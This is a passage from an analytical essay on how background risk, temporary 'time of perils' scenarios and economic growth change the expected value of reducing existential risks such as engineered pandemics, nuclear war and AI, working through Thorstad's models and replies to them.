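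The speed of growth also matters in the philosopher Christian Tarsney's model of space settlement. Tarsney compares two ways of spending a million dollars, one that certainly provides 10,000 years of healthy life and one that slightly raises humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years. If humanity then settles the stars at a tenth of the speed of light, the second is better as long as the extinction risk is below about 1.3% per century. Thorstad changes the model so that each new colony needs a thousand years to mature before it sends out its own settlers, which lowers the threshold to about 0.15% per century.

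The value of a century could also shrink. Thorstad cites a projection that if birth rates settle at 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even without a catastrophe. On a view that counts future lives, this decline would make survival less valuable, but it would also make later risks matter less. If, for illustration, each century is worth half as much as the one before, surviving this century is worth $1.98v$ when the period risk is 1% and $1.65v$ when it is 21%, a fall of only a sixth. With constant value, it would fall from $100v$ to $4.8v$. Background risk therefore weakens the case for a programme most when that case depends on a very long future.

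### Reworking an estimate for biosecurity

Most programmes target a single danger. In Thorstad's split, $r=b+n$, a programme that cuts only the biological part $b$ by a fraction $f$ this century is worth

$$fb\,\frac{v}{r} = fv\,\frac{b}{r}.$$

This is the value of cutting all risks by $f$, multiplied by the targeted risk's share of the total. The total risk no longer cancels, so adding non-biological risks to $n$ makes the programme less valuable.

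Thorstad uses this split to rework a well-known estimate. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) estimated the cost per year of life saved by preventing a biological catastrophe that ends humanity. They assumed that $250 billion would cut the risk by 1% and that, without such a catastrophe, humanity would continue with ten billion people for a million years. Extinction would therefore destroy $L=10^{16}$ years of life. If an intervention costs $C$ and reduces the risk by a fraction $R$, and $N$ catastrophes are expected per century, each year of life saved costs $C/(NLR)$.

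They estimated $N$ in three ways. The first used an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford, where the median participant put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.05% for a natural pandemic and 2% for an engineered one. This gives a range for $N$ of 0.0005 to 0.02 and a cost of $0.125 to $5 per year of life. For the second, they took a published estimate of the chance that laboratory accidents in the United States cause a pandemic, multiplied it by eight to allow for deliberate misuse and research in other countries, and assumed that 1 in 10,000 such pandemics would end humanity's future. This gives a cost of $31 to $1,600. The third extrapolated from the death tolls of past wars and terrorist attacks and gives $18 to $50. All these costs are far below the tens of thousands of dollars at which many governments value a year of life.

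Thorstad keeps the cost, the size of the cut and the population of ten billion, but gives humanity a constant chance $r$ of extinction in each century. A century contains $10^{12}$ years of life, so cutting biological risk by 1% in every century adds

$$10^{12}\left(\frac{1}{r-0.01b}-\frac{1}{r}\right) = 10^{12}\,\frac{0.01b}{r(r-0.01b)}$$

expected years of life. If $r$ is 20% and $b$ is 2%, that is about five billion years of life, at $50 each. If the programme lowers the risk only in this century, the gain is $10^{12}\times0.01b/r$, or one billion years of life at $250 each. Thorstad's full ranges for the survey-based estimate are $50 to $200 for a permanent cut and $250 to $1,000 for a cut that lasts one century.

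Two numbers in the working paper need correcting. Thorstad gives the lower survey-based value of $N$ as 0.005, ten times the original figure, which understates the cost of the most expensive cases by a factor of ten. The paper also gives a cost of $13 for a one-century cut at a total risk of 1%. That figure assumes a biological risk of 2%, twice the total. According to a footnote, biological risk should be capped at 1% in this case. The cost is then $25.

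| Duration of the 1% cut | Total risk per century | Thorstad's range | Corrected range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every century | 20% | $50–200 | $50–2,000 |
| This century only | 20% | $250–1,000 | $250–10,000 |
| Every century | 1% | $0.25–0.50 | $0.25–5 |
| This century only | 1% | $13–50 | $25–500 |

The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that the best global health programmes save a life for several thousand dollars, which Thorstad converts into roughly $100 per year of life. At a total risk of 20%, a one-century cut costs more than that throughout the corrected range, though it would still meet the standard many governments use. Under the other two estimates of biological risk, a one-century cut costs between $35,000 and $3.1 million per year of life at the same total risk.

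At a total risk of 1%, a permanent cut happens to cost almost the same as in the original estimate. Millett and Snyder-Beattie count one century's catastrophes and multiply them by a future of 10,000 centuries. In the constant-risk model, humanity can expect a future of only about 100 centuries, but the programme lowers the risk in each of them, so the multiplier is 100 × 100, which is also 10,000. At a total risk of 20%, the multiplier is only 5 × 5, or 25, so the cost is 400 times as high.

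Thorstad compares the original estimate with one for a permanent cut in risk. But since the original formula contains only one century's risk, it arguably describes a cut that lasts one century. On that reading, at a total risk of 20%, the cost rises by a factor of 2,000 instead of 400. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's lowest cost estimate also works only if risk falls in later centuries. For humanity to expect another million years, total risk would have to be about 0.01% per century, which is impossible if biological risk alone stays at 2%.

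Ord thinks it is reasonable to assign humanity the expected lifespan of a typical species, and more contentious to assume that risk stays high. He adds that even a 1 in 400 chance of lasting as long as the nautilus would alone give humanity an expected lifespan of more than a million years. Another commenter asked why it is more contentious to assume that risk stays high, and called this the main point of disagreement.

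The long record of human survival supports Ord on natural risks. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) inferred from our species' existence for at least 200,000 years that the annual risk of natural extinction is probably below 1 in 87,000, or about 0.1% per century. The longer record of the genus *Homo* suggests a limit of about 0.01% per century, the same risk that a million-year future implies. But we can't use this evidence to judge whether the risk from engineered pandemics or AI will stay high, because humanity has no comparable record of surviving them.

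### Nuclear war alongside a recurring AI risk

The constant-risk model also changes the answer to the foundation's question about nuclear war. Suppose that nuclear war has a 1% chance of ending humanity's future in every century, and that a programme cuts this risk by a tenth, to 0.9%. The next table compares a world with no other existential risk to one that also has a 20% AI risk in every century. The middle column uses Thorstad's assumption that two catastrophes never strike in the same century, and the last column treats the risks as independent. Values are in years of human existence, so $v$ is 100 years.

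| Gain from the nuclear programme | No AI risk | 20% AI risk, never coinciding with nuclear war | 20% AI risk, independent of nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving this century | 0.10 points | 0.10 points | 0.08 points |
| Value if the cut lasts one century | 10 years | 0.48 years | 0.38 years |
| Value if the cut is permanent | 1,111 years | 2.3 years | 1.9 years |

Within a single century, an independent AI risk reduces the benefit of cutting another risk by a fifth, as the product rule implies. But if the AI risk returns every century, it divides the value of cutting the other risk for one century by about 21 on Thorstad's assumption, or by 26 if the risks are independent. It divides the value of a permanent cut by nearly 500 on Thorstad's assumption, or by about 600 if the risks are independent.

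The reason is that the AI risk also shortens the future that the programme saves. Without the AI risk, surviving this century is worth 100 centuries. With it, the total risk is 21% and surviving is worth $1/0.21$, or about 4.8 centuries. The ratio of these two values is the factor of 21. If the risks are independent, a fifth of the people the programme saves die in an AI catastrophe this century anyway, which raises the factor to 26.

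AI risk makes a permanent cut less valuable because the cut has fewer centuries in which to prevent a war, and each war it prevents saves a shorter future. Each effect divides the cut's value by 21, so together they divide it by 441. The rest of the factor of nearly 500 arises because the cut itself lengthens the future, which gives the programme more centuries in which to work. With no AI risk, lowering the total risk from 1% to 0.9% makes humanity's expected future 11% longer, while with AI risk, lowering it from 21% to 20.9% adds almost nothing.

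The foundation's original programme cuts nuclear risk from 5% to 4%. Over one century, it is worth about twice as much at an AI risk of 1% as at 50%. If both risks return every century and are independent, and the programme lasts only for this century, it is worth about 17 times as much at an AI risk of 1% as at 50%.

This is still not a reason for the foundation to prefer AI work to nuclear work, because the shorter future reduces the value of both in the same proportion when the cuts last one century. Permanent reductions are also strong complements here, so if somebody else eliminated the AI risk for good, the permanent nuclear programme would become hundreds of times more valuable.

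### Does the AI risk return?

These factors are this large only if humanity faces the same 20% AI risk every century. Many people who worry about AI are instead thinking of a single dangerous transition that ends either in catastrophe or with AI under control. If the 20% risk applied only to this century, it would reduce the value of cutting nuclear risk by a fifth, from 10 years to 8 for a one-century cut and from 1,111 years to 889 for a permanent one.

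In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, Bentham's Bulldog (2025) objects to Thorstad's treatment of background risk, arguing that advanced AI has a real chance of making human extinction almost impossible for billions of years. Suppose there is a 10% chance that such safety is possible at all, and that even if a programme prevents one catastrophe, humanity has only a 10% chance of escaping the others before reaching it. Together, these odds would reduce the value of the programme by a factor of 100, which would barely matter if the future could contain $10^{52}$ lives.

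The arithmetic differs from Thorstad's because humanity faces these background risks only once, with a 90% chance of extinction. They reduce the expected value of the safe period afterwards only by a factor of ten, however long that period lasts. In the constant-risk model, the chance of reaching a given century falls towards zero as the century gets more distant. Bentham's Bulldog adds that even a civilisation certain to end within 10,000 years might create enormous value every year, for example through large numbers of happy digital minds. As in the example of rapid growth, reducing risk would then be very valuable even if the period risk stayed at 20%.

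The argument holds even if safety is unlikely. Suppose a funder is 99% sure that later centuries will each have a 21% risk, but sees a 1% chance that the risk will be only 0.01% per century. Surviving this century is worth 4.8 centuries in the first case and 10,000 in the second, for an average of about 105. The nuclear programme that lasts one century is then worth 10.5 years, slightly more than it was worth with no AI risk. Averaging the risks instead would be a mistake, because the average is still about 21%, which implies a future of about five centuries.

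Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, replies that a probability like 1% needs evidence. The optimistic scenario combines a high risk now, a fall by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and then a million years or longer without the risk rising again. Thorstad does not think it obvious that this combination deserves a probability of even 1 in 100,000. At that probability, the nuclear programme would be worth only 0.49 years, almost the same as if the risk were certain to stay high. He also warns that defenders of existential risk work can't keep answering objections by assigning each favourable assumption a small probability. Three independent assumptions with a 1% chance each would together divide the value by a million.

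The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell, whom Thorstad criticises in the post, answered in the comments that he had only been explaining how expected value works, and that his 1% was an illustration. He complained that Thorstad's earlier work had called the case for falling risk inconclusive, as if that were enough to dismiss it. Yetter-Chappell is right, because an inconclusive case can still support a 1% probability, which is enough to restore the programme's value. But anyone who relies on the 1% still has to defend it, since almost all of the programme's value comes from that one unlikely scenario. Ord suggests that it might be better to criticise such estimates by asking whether people should act on expected value when so much of it comes from extreme cases.

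### Other paths for the risk

The risk from a recurring danger can also change over time. Muñoz Morán built a version of the model in which both the risk and the value of the future can vary from year to year. A constant risk of 20% per century becomes about 0.223% per year. Switching from centuries to years raises the value of the future from 400 to 448 years, because the yearly model also counts the years that humanity lives through in the century when it goes extinct. The length of the period therefore makes little difference if the risk is constant.

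The yearly model is more useful for measuring how long a programme's effects last, which Muñoz Morán calls persistence. A law restricting the computing power available for AI might survive for only five years, until a new government repeals it, while a shield against asteroids could work for thousands of years. If a programme cuts a constant risk $r$ by a small fraction $f$ for $P$ years, and each year has value $v$, the cut is worth approximately

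$$fv\,\frac{1-(1-r)^P}{r}.$$

The table gives Muñoz Morán's results for a relative cut of 0.01%, in years of human existence at today's value. Value does not grow in any of these cases. In the third column, two dangerous periods alternate with two safer ones, and in the last column the risk declines exponentially.

| Duration of the cut | Constant risk | One dangerous period, then safety | Two dangerous periods | Declining risk |
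|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.0001 | 0.0018 | 0.0015 | 0.0001 |
| 5 years | 0.0005 | 0.0089 | 0.0073 | 0.0005 |
| 50 years | 0.0047 | 0.088 | 0.073 | 0.0050 |
| 500 years | 0.030 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.032 |
| 2,000 years | 0.044 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.049 |

A second dangerous period lowers the value of a cut in risk that lasts up to 50 years by only about 18%. That is roughly what one would expect if the second period had about a 20% chance of ending humanity's future, since it adds just one more danger to survive. A risk that returns once or twice therefore lowers the value of such a cut far less than one that returns every century. A second period raises the value of a cut that lasts 2,000 years, because the cut helps humanity survive both periods.

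Reducing a declining risk is worth barely more than reducing a constant one, at least with the rate of decline Muñoz Morán chose. A general belief that humanity is slowly getting safer is therefore not enough to justify placing a much higher value on reducing risk. The difference depends on how quickly the risk falls and how low it eventually gets, and the report warns that the results for declining risk are sensitive to the parameters and the time horizon.

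Growth in value makes a larger difference than any of these risk paths. If risk is constant, a one-year cut in risk is worth 0.0001 years when value stays the same and 36 years when value grows rapidly and then levels out at a very high ceiling. Across all the combinations of risk and growth that Muñoz Morán considers, a five-year cut is worth anywhere from 0.0005 to about 55,000 years. The choice of scenario matters far more than any plausible disagreement about how well the programme works. Muñoz Morán recommends against putting much confidence in any single estimate.

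Making a programme last longer helps most when its effects would otherwise be brief. If the risk is otherwise constant, extending a reduction from five years to ten nearly doubles its value, while extending it from 500 years to 1,000 adds only a third, because humanity will probably not survive long enough to benefit from the later years. Muñoz Morán doubts that many programmes will lower the risk for more than 50 years, since political and technological changes tend to weaken their effects. A programme that lasts ten years may also deserve credit for only the first five if another government would have introduced the same safeguards five years later anyway.

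## What changes if the danger is temporary

Most people who think existential risk is high today don't expect it to stay that high. They believe humanity has recently gained the power to destroy itself and will be much safer once it learns to control that power. The astronomer Carl Sagan called this dangerous stage "the time of perils". If it ends soon, the constant-risk model badly undervalues survival, because humanity may have a very long future afterward.

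In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad examines the claims, often made together, that existential risk is very high (for example, 20% this century) and that the best available ways of reducing it have astronomical value. He argues that the best way to reconcile them is the time of perils hypothesis, which says that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there if humanity survives. High present risk therefore supports an astronomical value for reducing it only if the risk soon becomes very low. People who make this case for existential risk work have to defend a forecast about later centuries, though the objection doesn't require risk to stay high.

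### A dangerous period followed by safety

Suppose that the dangerous period lasts $N$ centuries, counting this one, and that the period risk in each of them is $r$. If humanity survives, the risk drops to a post-peril level $r_l$ and stays there. Every century has the same value $v$. By the formula for constant risk, the safe future is worth

$$V_{\text{SAFE}} = \frac{v(1-r_l)}{r_l},$$

which is 9,999 centuries if the post-peril risk is 0.01% per century.

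A programme that cuts this century's risk by a fraction $f$ adds $fr$ to the chance of surviving the century. If humanity does survive it, $N-1$ dangerous centuries remain, and the chance of getting through all of them is $(1-r)^{N-1}$. Surviving this century is therefore worth

$$v\left[1+(1-r)+\cdots+(1-r)^{N-1}\right] + (1-r)^{N-1}V_{\text{SAFE}}.$$

The sum in the square brackets equals $[1-(1-r)^N]/r$. Multiplying everything by $fr$ gives the value of the programme:

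$$fv\left[1-(1-r)^N\right] + r(1-r)^{N-1}fV_{\text{SAFE}}.$$

The first term is the value the programme adds during the dangerous period. It cannot exceed $fv$, which was the programme's entire value in the constant-risk model. Any value much above $fv$ has to come from the second term, which Thorstad calls the "crucial factor". This term is the absolute reduction in risk, multiplied by the chance of surviving the other dangerous centuries and by the value of the safe future.

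The table shows part of Thorstad's results for a 10% relative cut in risk this century when the risk during the dangerous period is 20% per century.

| Post-peril risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.6v$ | $0.4v$ | $0.1v$ |
| 0.1% | $16v$ | $2.8v$ | $0.1v$ |
| 0.01% | $160v$ | $26.9v$ | $0.1v$ |

In the most favourable case, the programme adds two percentage points to the chance of surviving this century. Humanity then has an 80% chance of surviving the second dangerous century and reaching a future worth 9,999 centuries, so the programme is worth $0.02\times0.8\times9{,}999v$, or about $160v$. If the post-peril risk is 1%, the safe future is worth only 99 centuries, and the programme is worth about $1.6v$.

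Each additional dangerous century multiplies the chance of reaching safety by 0.8. If the danger lasts fifty centuries, only about 1 in 56,000 of the futures that the programme saves ever reach safety, so the level of risk afterwards hardly affects the programme's value. The programme would be worth $160v$ again only if the risk after the dangerous period were about 1 in 450 million per century. Humanity could then expect to last 45 billion years, more than three times the age of the universe.

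Thorstad compares the two situations to a dangerous weekend and a dangerous year. Someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend, with a long and happy life ahead if they survive, has a 64% chance of surviving and should spend a lot on getting through it. Someone who faces the same daily risk for a whole year has about a 4 in $10^{36}$ chance of surviving. They will almost certainly die whatever they do, so they should spend the money on enjoying the time they have left.

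*Summary*, Harris's plain-language account of Thorstad's paper, describes the hypothesis as a dangerous period of less than 50 centuries followed by a risk of less than 1% per century. Those limits are too generous, because 20 dangerous centuries followed by a risk of 0.1% per century would satisfy both, yet Thorstad's full table gives a value of only $0.4v$ for that case.

The post-peril risk also has to include any later relapses. Suppose the risk falls to 0.01% per century but rises to 10% in every hundredth century. The safe future is then worth about 913 centuries instead of 9,999, and the programme that was worth $160v$ is worth about $15v$. A long calm period after the present danger would not be enough to give the programme its higher value if similar dangers kept returning.

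Growth in value can partly make up for a higher post-peril risk. Thorstad strongly doubts that any further change to the model could produce a very high value if the later risk is 1% or the danger lasts 50 centuries. He is probably right about the long danger, but the 1% risk is less of an obstacle. If every century after the danger were worth a thousand times as much as this one, the $1.6v$ in the table would become almost $1{,}600v$, while the $0.1v$ for a danger of 50 centuries would rise to only $3.7v$, even with a post-peril risk of 0.01%. The claim that risk must become very low therefore depends on later centuries not being enormously more valuable than this one.

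The dangerous period may also be shorter than two centuries. Muñoz Morán uses an example in which the risk is about 20% over the next 100 years and 0.01% per year after that, in a universe that lasts 10,000 years. A programme that halves the risk for the first five years is then worth about 29 years of human existence, compared with 2.5 years if the higher risk never ended. The gain is modest because 0.01% per year is still about 1% per century.

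### When a higher risk makes work more valuable

A higher risk can make a programme more valuable if the dangerous period is short, which never happens in the constant-risk model. For a relative cut in risk, the key factor in its value is proportional to $r(1-r)^{N-1}$, which is largest when $r = 1/N$. The value of the cut therefore rises with the risk until the risk reaches 50% if the danger lasts two centuries, or 10% if it lasts ten.

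If the danger lasts two centuries and the post-peril risk is 0.01%, a 10% relative cut in the present risk is worth about $20v$ when that risk is 2%, $160v$ when it is 20% and $250v$ when it is 50%. If the danger lasts ten centuries, the same cut is worth $17v$ at a risk of 2%, $39v$ at 10% and $27v$ at 20%. Someone who expects a brief danger can therefore consistently argue that the work matters more because the risk is high, as long as a programme would remove the same fraction of a larger risk. If it would instead remove a fixed number of percentage points, a higher risk does not change the value of the cut when the danger lasts one century, and lowers it when the danger lasts longer.

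### Every large risk has to fall

Thorstad's model treats all existential risk as a single number. If $s_1, \dots, s_n$ are the levels of several independent risks after the dangerous period, the product rule gives a post-peril risk of

$$r_l = 1-(1-s_1)(1-s_2)\cdots(1-s_n) \approx s_1+s_2+\cdots+s_n.$$

The approximation works because all the remaining risks are small. The dangerous period ends only when every large risk has fallen, because any one that stays high keeps the sum high. If AI risk falls to 0.01% per century but nuclear risk stays at 1%, the future is worth about 98 centuries, compared with about 5,000 if both fall to 0.01%.

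A recurring nuclear risk therefore greatly reduces the value of surviving a one-off AI danger. Suppose AI risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every later century, nuclear risk this century is 1%, and an AI programme cuts this century's AI risk to 18%.

| Nuclear risk in each later century | Value of the future after this century | Gain from the AI programme |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98 centuries | 2 centuries |
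| 0.1% | 908 centuries | 18 centuries |
| 0.01% | 4,999 centuries | 99 centuries |
| None | 9,999 centuries | 198 centuries |

The AI programme raises the chance of surviving this century by 1.98 percentage points in every row, but the future it saves is about a hundred times as long in the last row as in the first. The second row uses Ord's estimate for nuclear war. A risk of that size reduces the value of AI work by only 0.1% if it lasts one century, but by about 91% if it returns every century forever. Ord's estimate covers a single century, so it doesn't imply that the risk will stay at that level in later centuries.

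Lasting reductions in nuclear risk can be extremely valuable for the same reason. If nuclear risk would otherwise stay at 1% forever, an agreement that permanently lowered it to 0.01%, starting next century, would add about 3,900 centuries to humanity's expected future. Eliminating this century's AI risk would add only about 20 centuries. But this comparison assumes that nuclear risk would never fall without the agreement, and that an agreement signed today would hold for thousands of centuries.

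Suppose instead that nuclear risk would fall to 0.01% anyway after ten more centuries. The agreement would then add about 375 centuries, and eliminating the AI risk would add about 900. So the value of a lasting nuclear reduction depends on how long the nuclear danger would otherwise last. A programme that makes nuclear war less likely for only a few decades is valuable because it makes humanity more likely to survive those decades, but it doesn't lower the post-peril risk.

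The length of the nuclear danger matters less when the risk per century is small. If each risk $i$ lasts $N_i$ centuries at a level of $r_i$ per century, the chance of reaching safety is approximately the product of the terms $(1-r_i)^{N_i}$. With one century of AI risk at 20% and ten centuries of nuclear risk at 1%, this chance is about 72%. Using a single $r$ and $N$ in the formula would apply the combined risk of 20.8% to all ten centuries and understate the chance as only 10%.

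Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice* examines a common version of the time of perils hypothesis, in which humanity becomes safe by building powerful AI that is aligned, meaning that its goals fit human values. On this view, AI is both the largest current danger and the way to end all the others. For this to work, the aligned AI would have to be able to solve the other existential risks and stop any misaligned AI built later. It would have to remain aligned indefinitely and never come under the control of people who would misuse it. This version of the hypothesis also requires that no unknown danger strikes before anyone has prepared for it.

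Each of these conditions could fail separately, and nuclear war is a plausible example. According to the report, wars between great powers are likely to be even harder to prevent than natural disasters, and AI could make them harder still by speeding up arms races. Natural disasters might also set a lower limit on the post-peril risk. Ord puts the natural existential risk over the next century at 1 in 10,000, which equals the total post-peril risk in the most favourable row of Thorstad's table. To reach that row, humanity would have to eliminate nearly all the risk it creates itself, or lower the natural risk too.

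### Averaging over possible futures

Yetter-Chappell's reply to Thorstad, that even a 1% chance of lasting safety can make the work valuable, also applies to Thorstad's table. If a funder gives a 1% probability to the most favourable case, in which the programme is worth $160v$, that case adds $1.6v$ to the programme's expected value. This is sixteen times the programme's value under constant risk, which is $0.1v$. If the funder gives the remaining 99% to constant risk, the total is about $1.7v$. The favourable case adds more than $0.1v$ whenever its probability is above 1 in 1,600.

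As before, the funder has to average the values of the possible futures, not the risks. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad's argument, applies this to estimates of the yearly extinction risk by two economists. Nicholas Stern's figure is 0.1%, which Yew-Kwang Ng thinks is at least ten times too high. The critique observes that someone who finds both estimates equally credible should end up much closer to Ng's.

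If we take Ng's figure as 0.01% per year, humanity can expect to last about 1,000 years on Stern's estimate and 10,000 years on Ng's. Averaging the two lifespans gives 5,500 years, which corresponds to a constant risk of about 0.018% per year. Averaging the two risks instead gives 0.055% per year, and an expected lifespan of only about 1,800 years. The longer the period, the more the average chance of survival depends on the lower risk estimate. After 10,000 years, humanity has a 37% chance of still existing if Ng is right and a chance of about 1 in 22,000 if Stern is.

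The table's most favourable case may also be too pessimistic. Its risk of 0.01% per century leaves practically no chance of surviving for a billion years. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of lasting that long. A post-peril risk of about 1 in 14 million per century would give humanity an even chance. If the danger lasted two centuries first, the programme would then be worth about $230{,}000v$. Even if this case had a probability of only 1 in 100,000, it would add $2.3v$ to the programme's expected value, though Thorstad thinks that probability may be too high for the optimistic scenario.

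### Relying on small probabilities

The strength of this reply depends on how probable the favourable case is. Rethink Priorities divides the full argument for existential risk work, in the version that relies on aligned AI, into 18 premises, including claims about present AI risk, the quality of future lives and the ethics of creating people. If all 18 were necessary and independent, and each had a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be 0.00038%. At 75% each, it would be 0.56%.

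Multiplying $160v$ by the first probability gives $0.0006v$, and multiplying it by the second gives $0.9v$. So a moderate difference in confidence about each premise determines whether the favourable case is negligible or contributes nine times as much as the constant-risk model. Rethink Priorities presents these probabilities only as an illustration. The premises may not all be necessary, and several are probably correlated. For example, an AI that could solve the other existential risks would also be more likely to be able to stop a misaligned AI.

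The number of premises matters as much as the confidence in each. Only five of the 18 concern whether aligned AI would bring every risk down and keep it down. If each of those five has a 50% chance of being true, the probability that all five are true is 3.1%, and the contribution is $5v$. Splitting a claim into many steps can make almost anything look improbable, especially if people underestimate how much the truth of one step supports the next. A claim can also be true in more than one way, and the report accepts that existential risk might fall without help from AI.

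Rethink Priorities concludes that a low probability is reasonable for this version of the hypothesis. Someone who relied on this version alone would have to base their decisions on probabilities below 1%, and might need to be what philosophers call fanatical, meaning that they prefer a tiny chance of an enormous benefit to a near-certain good outcome. The work would be worth much less under decision theories that give less weight to small probabilities.

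Acting on a 1% probability is not fanatical by ordinary standards, since people insure their houses against less likely fires. The charge of fanaticism is much stronger at 1 in 100,000, where the programme's value depends on numbers nobody can check. But a strict cut-off would be hard to defend. If a funder ignored every future with a probability below 1%, raising the probability of the favourable case from 0.99% to 1% would raise the value of the programme in the example from $0.1v$ to $1.7v$.

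### Does high risk now imply high risk later?

In his other response, Thorstad notes that people who believe present risk is high usually point to new technologies with unprecedented destructive power. Future technology will probably be far more powerful, so *High risk, low reward* suggests that the same reasoning could imply even higher risk in later centuries. To avoid this conclusion, one needs a separate reason to think humanity will soon learn to manage its technologies.

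How much this argument lowers the probability of the favourable case depends on the kind of evidence we have for present danger. Evidence that is equally likely under temporary and permanent danger doesn't change the relative probabilities of the two. Discovering that a small group could cheaply make a lethal pathogen would suggest a lasting danger, because people would still have that knowledge centuries from now. Reckless risk-taking by companies trying to build the first very powerful AI is weaker evidence of danger in later centuries, because a race to be first eventually ends. Nuclear weapons are more like the pathogen, because governments can dismantle them but can't easily erase the knowledge of how to build them.

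A defender could answer that assuming the high risk is permanent is no more natural than assuming it is temporary. Humanity's long survival shows that extinction risk was low for most of its history, so if the risk is now 20% per century, something unusual must have happened. Without an argument, we shouldn't assign a tiny probability to either a lasting increase or a temporary one. This reply gives some reason to doubt probabilities like 1 in 100,000. But it doesn't show how low the risk will fall, and a fall to 1% per century would not be enough to reach the large values in Thorstad's table.

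Survival is a reason to expect lower risk later, but it doesn't make the programme more valuable. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 20% in every century or 0.1% in every century. The average risk today is about 10%. Anyone alive after ten more centuries should conclude that the lower risk is probably the true one. Their average would be about 2%, a fifth of today's, even though neither possible world has become safer. A 10% relative cut this century is worth $0.1v$ in both worlds, so it is worth $0.1v$ on average.

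The favourable case requires high risk now and low risk later in the same world. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the risk is 39% in every century, and a 50% chance that it is 1% this century and 0.01% in each century after that. A programme that cuts this century's risk by a relative 10% is worth $0.1v$ in the first world and $10v$ in the second, for an average of about $5v$. The average risk this century is 20%, so the programme removes two percentage points on average, and surviving this century is worth about 5,000 centuries on average. Multiplying these two averages gives $100v$, which is too high because most of the risk reduction occurs in the first world, where humanity will soon die out anyway.

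## Whether existential risk will fall

The most favourable case in Thorstad's table requires existential risk to fall from 20% per century to 0.01%. People have suggested that this could happen because humanity will become wiser or richer, because it will spread to other planets, or because advanced AI will protect it. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022) examined all of these arguments except the one about AI and called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false". The later version, *High risk, low reward*, claims only that the hypothesis is not well supported. This weaker claim is easier to defend, because flaws in the arguments that risk will fall are not evidence that it will stay high.

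### Growing wisdom

Sagan thought humanity was in danger because its power had grown faster than its wisdom, and Ord agrees. Ord treats humanity as a single agent that is still very young and may mature by acquiring "civilizational virtues" such as prudence, patience and unity. A civilisation could have these virtues even if its members don't. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom suggests more cautiously that an optimist could expect prejudice to decline this century and people to get used to thinking about global risks.

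Thorstad objects that neither Sagan nor Ord explains why humanity would become much wiser, or how greater wisdom would quickly make it much safer. He uses global unity as a test case. A government that cares only about its own citizens ignores most of the harm an existential catastrophe would do. If its country has 5% of the world's population, uniting with every other country would make safety at most twenty times as important to that government. If the risk fell in the same proportion, a 20% risk would become 1%, which is still too high to produce the large values in Thorstad's table.

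Only India and China have at least 5% of the world's population, though Thorstad says that many countries do. The factor, which is the world's population divided by the country's, would be about 24 for the United States and over 100 for Britain. Unity could also reduce some risks directly. Nuclear war is mainly a danger between rival states, so a political union with a single command over all nuclear weapons would remove most of that danger. But this would take far more unity than the United Nations or a trade agreement provides, and it would do little to stop a small group from making a pathogen.

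Thorstad also doubts that voters would tolerate a government much more patient than they are. He accepts that some reforms, such as appointing commissioners to protect future generations, have helped with climate policy. Such reforms might lower existential risk somewhat, but a modest fall adds little value in these models. If the risk fell from 20% to 5% per century, the future would be worth 19 centuries instead of four.

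### Growing wealth

The economic argument at least provides a mechanism. Some economists think that pollution rises as a poor country industrialises and falls once it is rich, a pattern they call an environmental Kuznets curve. Richer people gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they spend more on protecting themselves. Aschenbrenner (2020), in *Existential risk and growth*, argued that existential risk could follow the same curve. One part of his model economy produces consumption $C_t$ and the other produces safety $H_t$. The risk at time $t$ is

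$$\delta_t = \bar\delta\, C_t^{\varepsilon} H_t^{-\beta},$$

where $\varepsilon$ and $\beta$ measure how strongly consumption raises the risk and safety lowers it.

If $\varepsilon$ and $\beta$ are both 1, doubling consumption and safety together leaves the risk unchanged, so safety has to grow faster than consumption for the risk to fall. In an economy that allocates its workers and researchers optimally, this happens as the economy gets richer, and the risk eventually falls towards zero, provided that extra consumption loses its value quickly enough and $\varepsilon$ is not much larger than $\beta$. Aschenbrenner warns that it may be impossible to avert an eventual catastrophe if growth raises the risk too strongly and the returns to research diminish too quickly.

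Thorstad thinks this is probably the best argument for the hypothesis but objects that consumption isn't the main cause of existential risk. People who think the risk is high worry mostly about AI and engineered pathogens, which become more dangerous as technology advances. Spending more on safety may not help, because safety technology can also be dangerous. For example, a system that can deflect asteroids away from Earth could also deflect them towards it.

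Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, changed the model so that technology raises the risk directly, and they believe it now withstands Thorstad's criticism. Let $A_t$ be the highest consumption that technology allows and $x_t$ the fraction that society actually consumes. It gives up the rest for safety, for example by banning dangerous production methods or paying for pandemic detection. Then

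$$C_t = A_t x_t, \qquad \delta_t = \bar\delta\, A_t^{\alpha} x_t^{\beta}.$$

Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 2$. If technology doubles and people consume the same fraction as before, the risk doubles. If they instead keep consuming the same amount, the fraction $x_t$ halves. That alone would divide the risk by four, so with technology doubled, the risk falls by half. A society can always reduce risk this way if $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$. The model assumes this condition holds, so it doesn't address whether some dangers may be impossible to reduce this way.

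Whether society gives up enough consumption for safety depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value. Trammell and Aschenbrenner measure this with $\gamma$, the same quantity as Martin and Pindyck's $\eta$. Giving up 1% of consumption $C$ lowers welfare by an amount proportional to $C^{1-\gamma}$, so at $\gamma = 2$ the loss halves each time consumption doubles. Meanwhile, the value of survival levels off, so society accepts less risk as it grows richer. If $\gamma$ is above 1, the risk falls fast enough for humanity to have some chance of surviving indefinitely. If $\gamma$ is exactly 1, the risk falls only in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ is time, and catastrophe is certain eventually.

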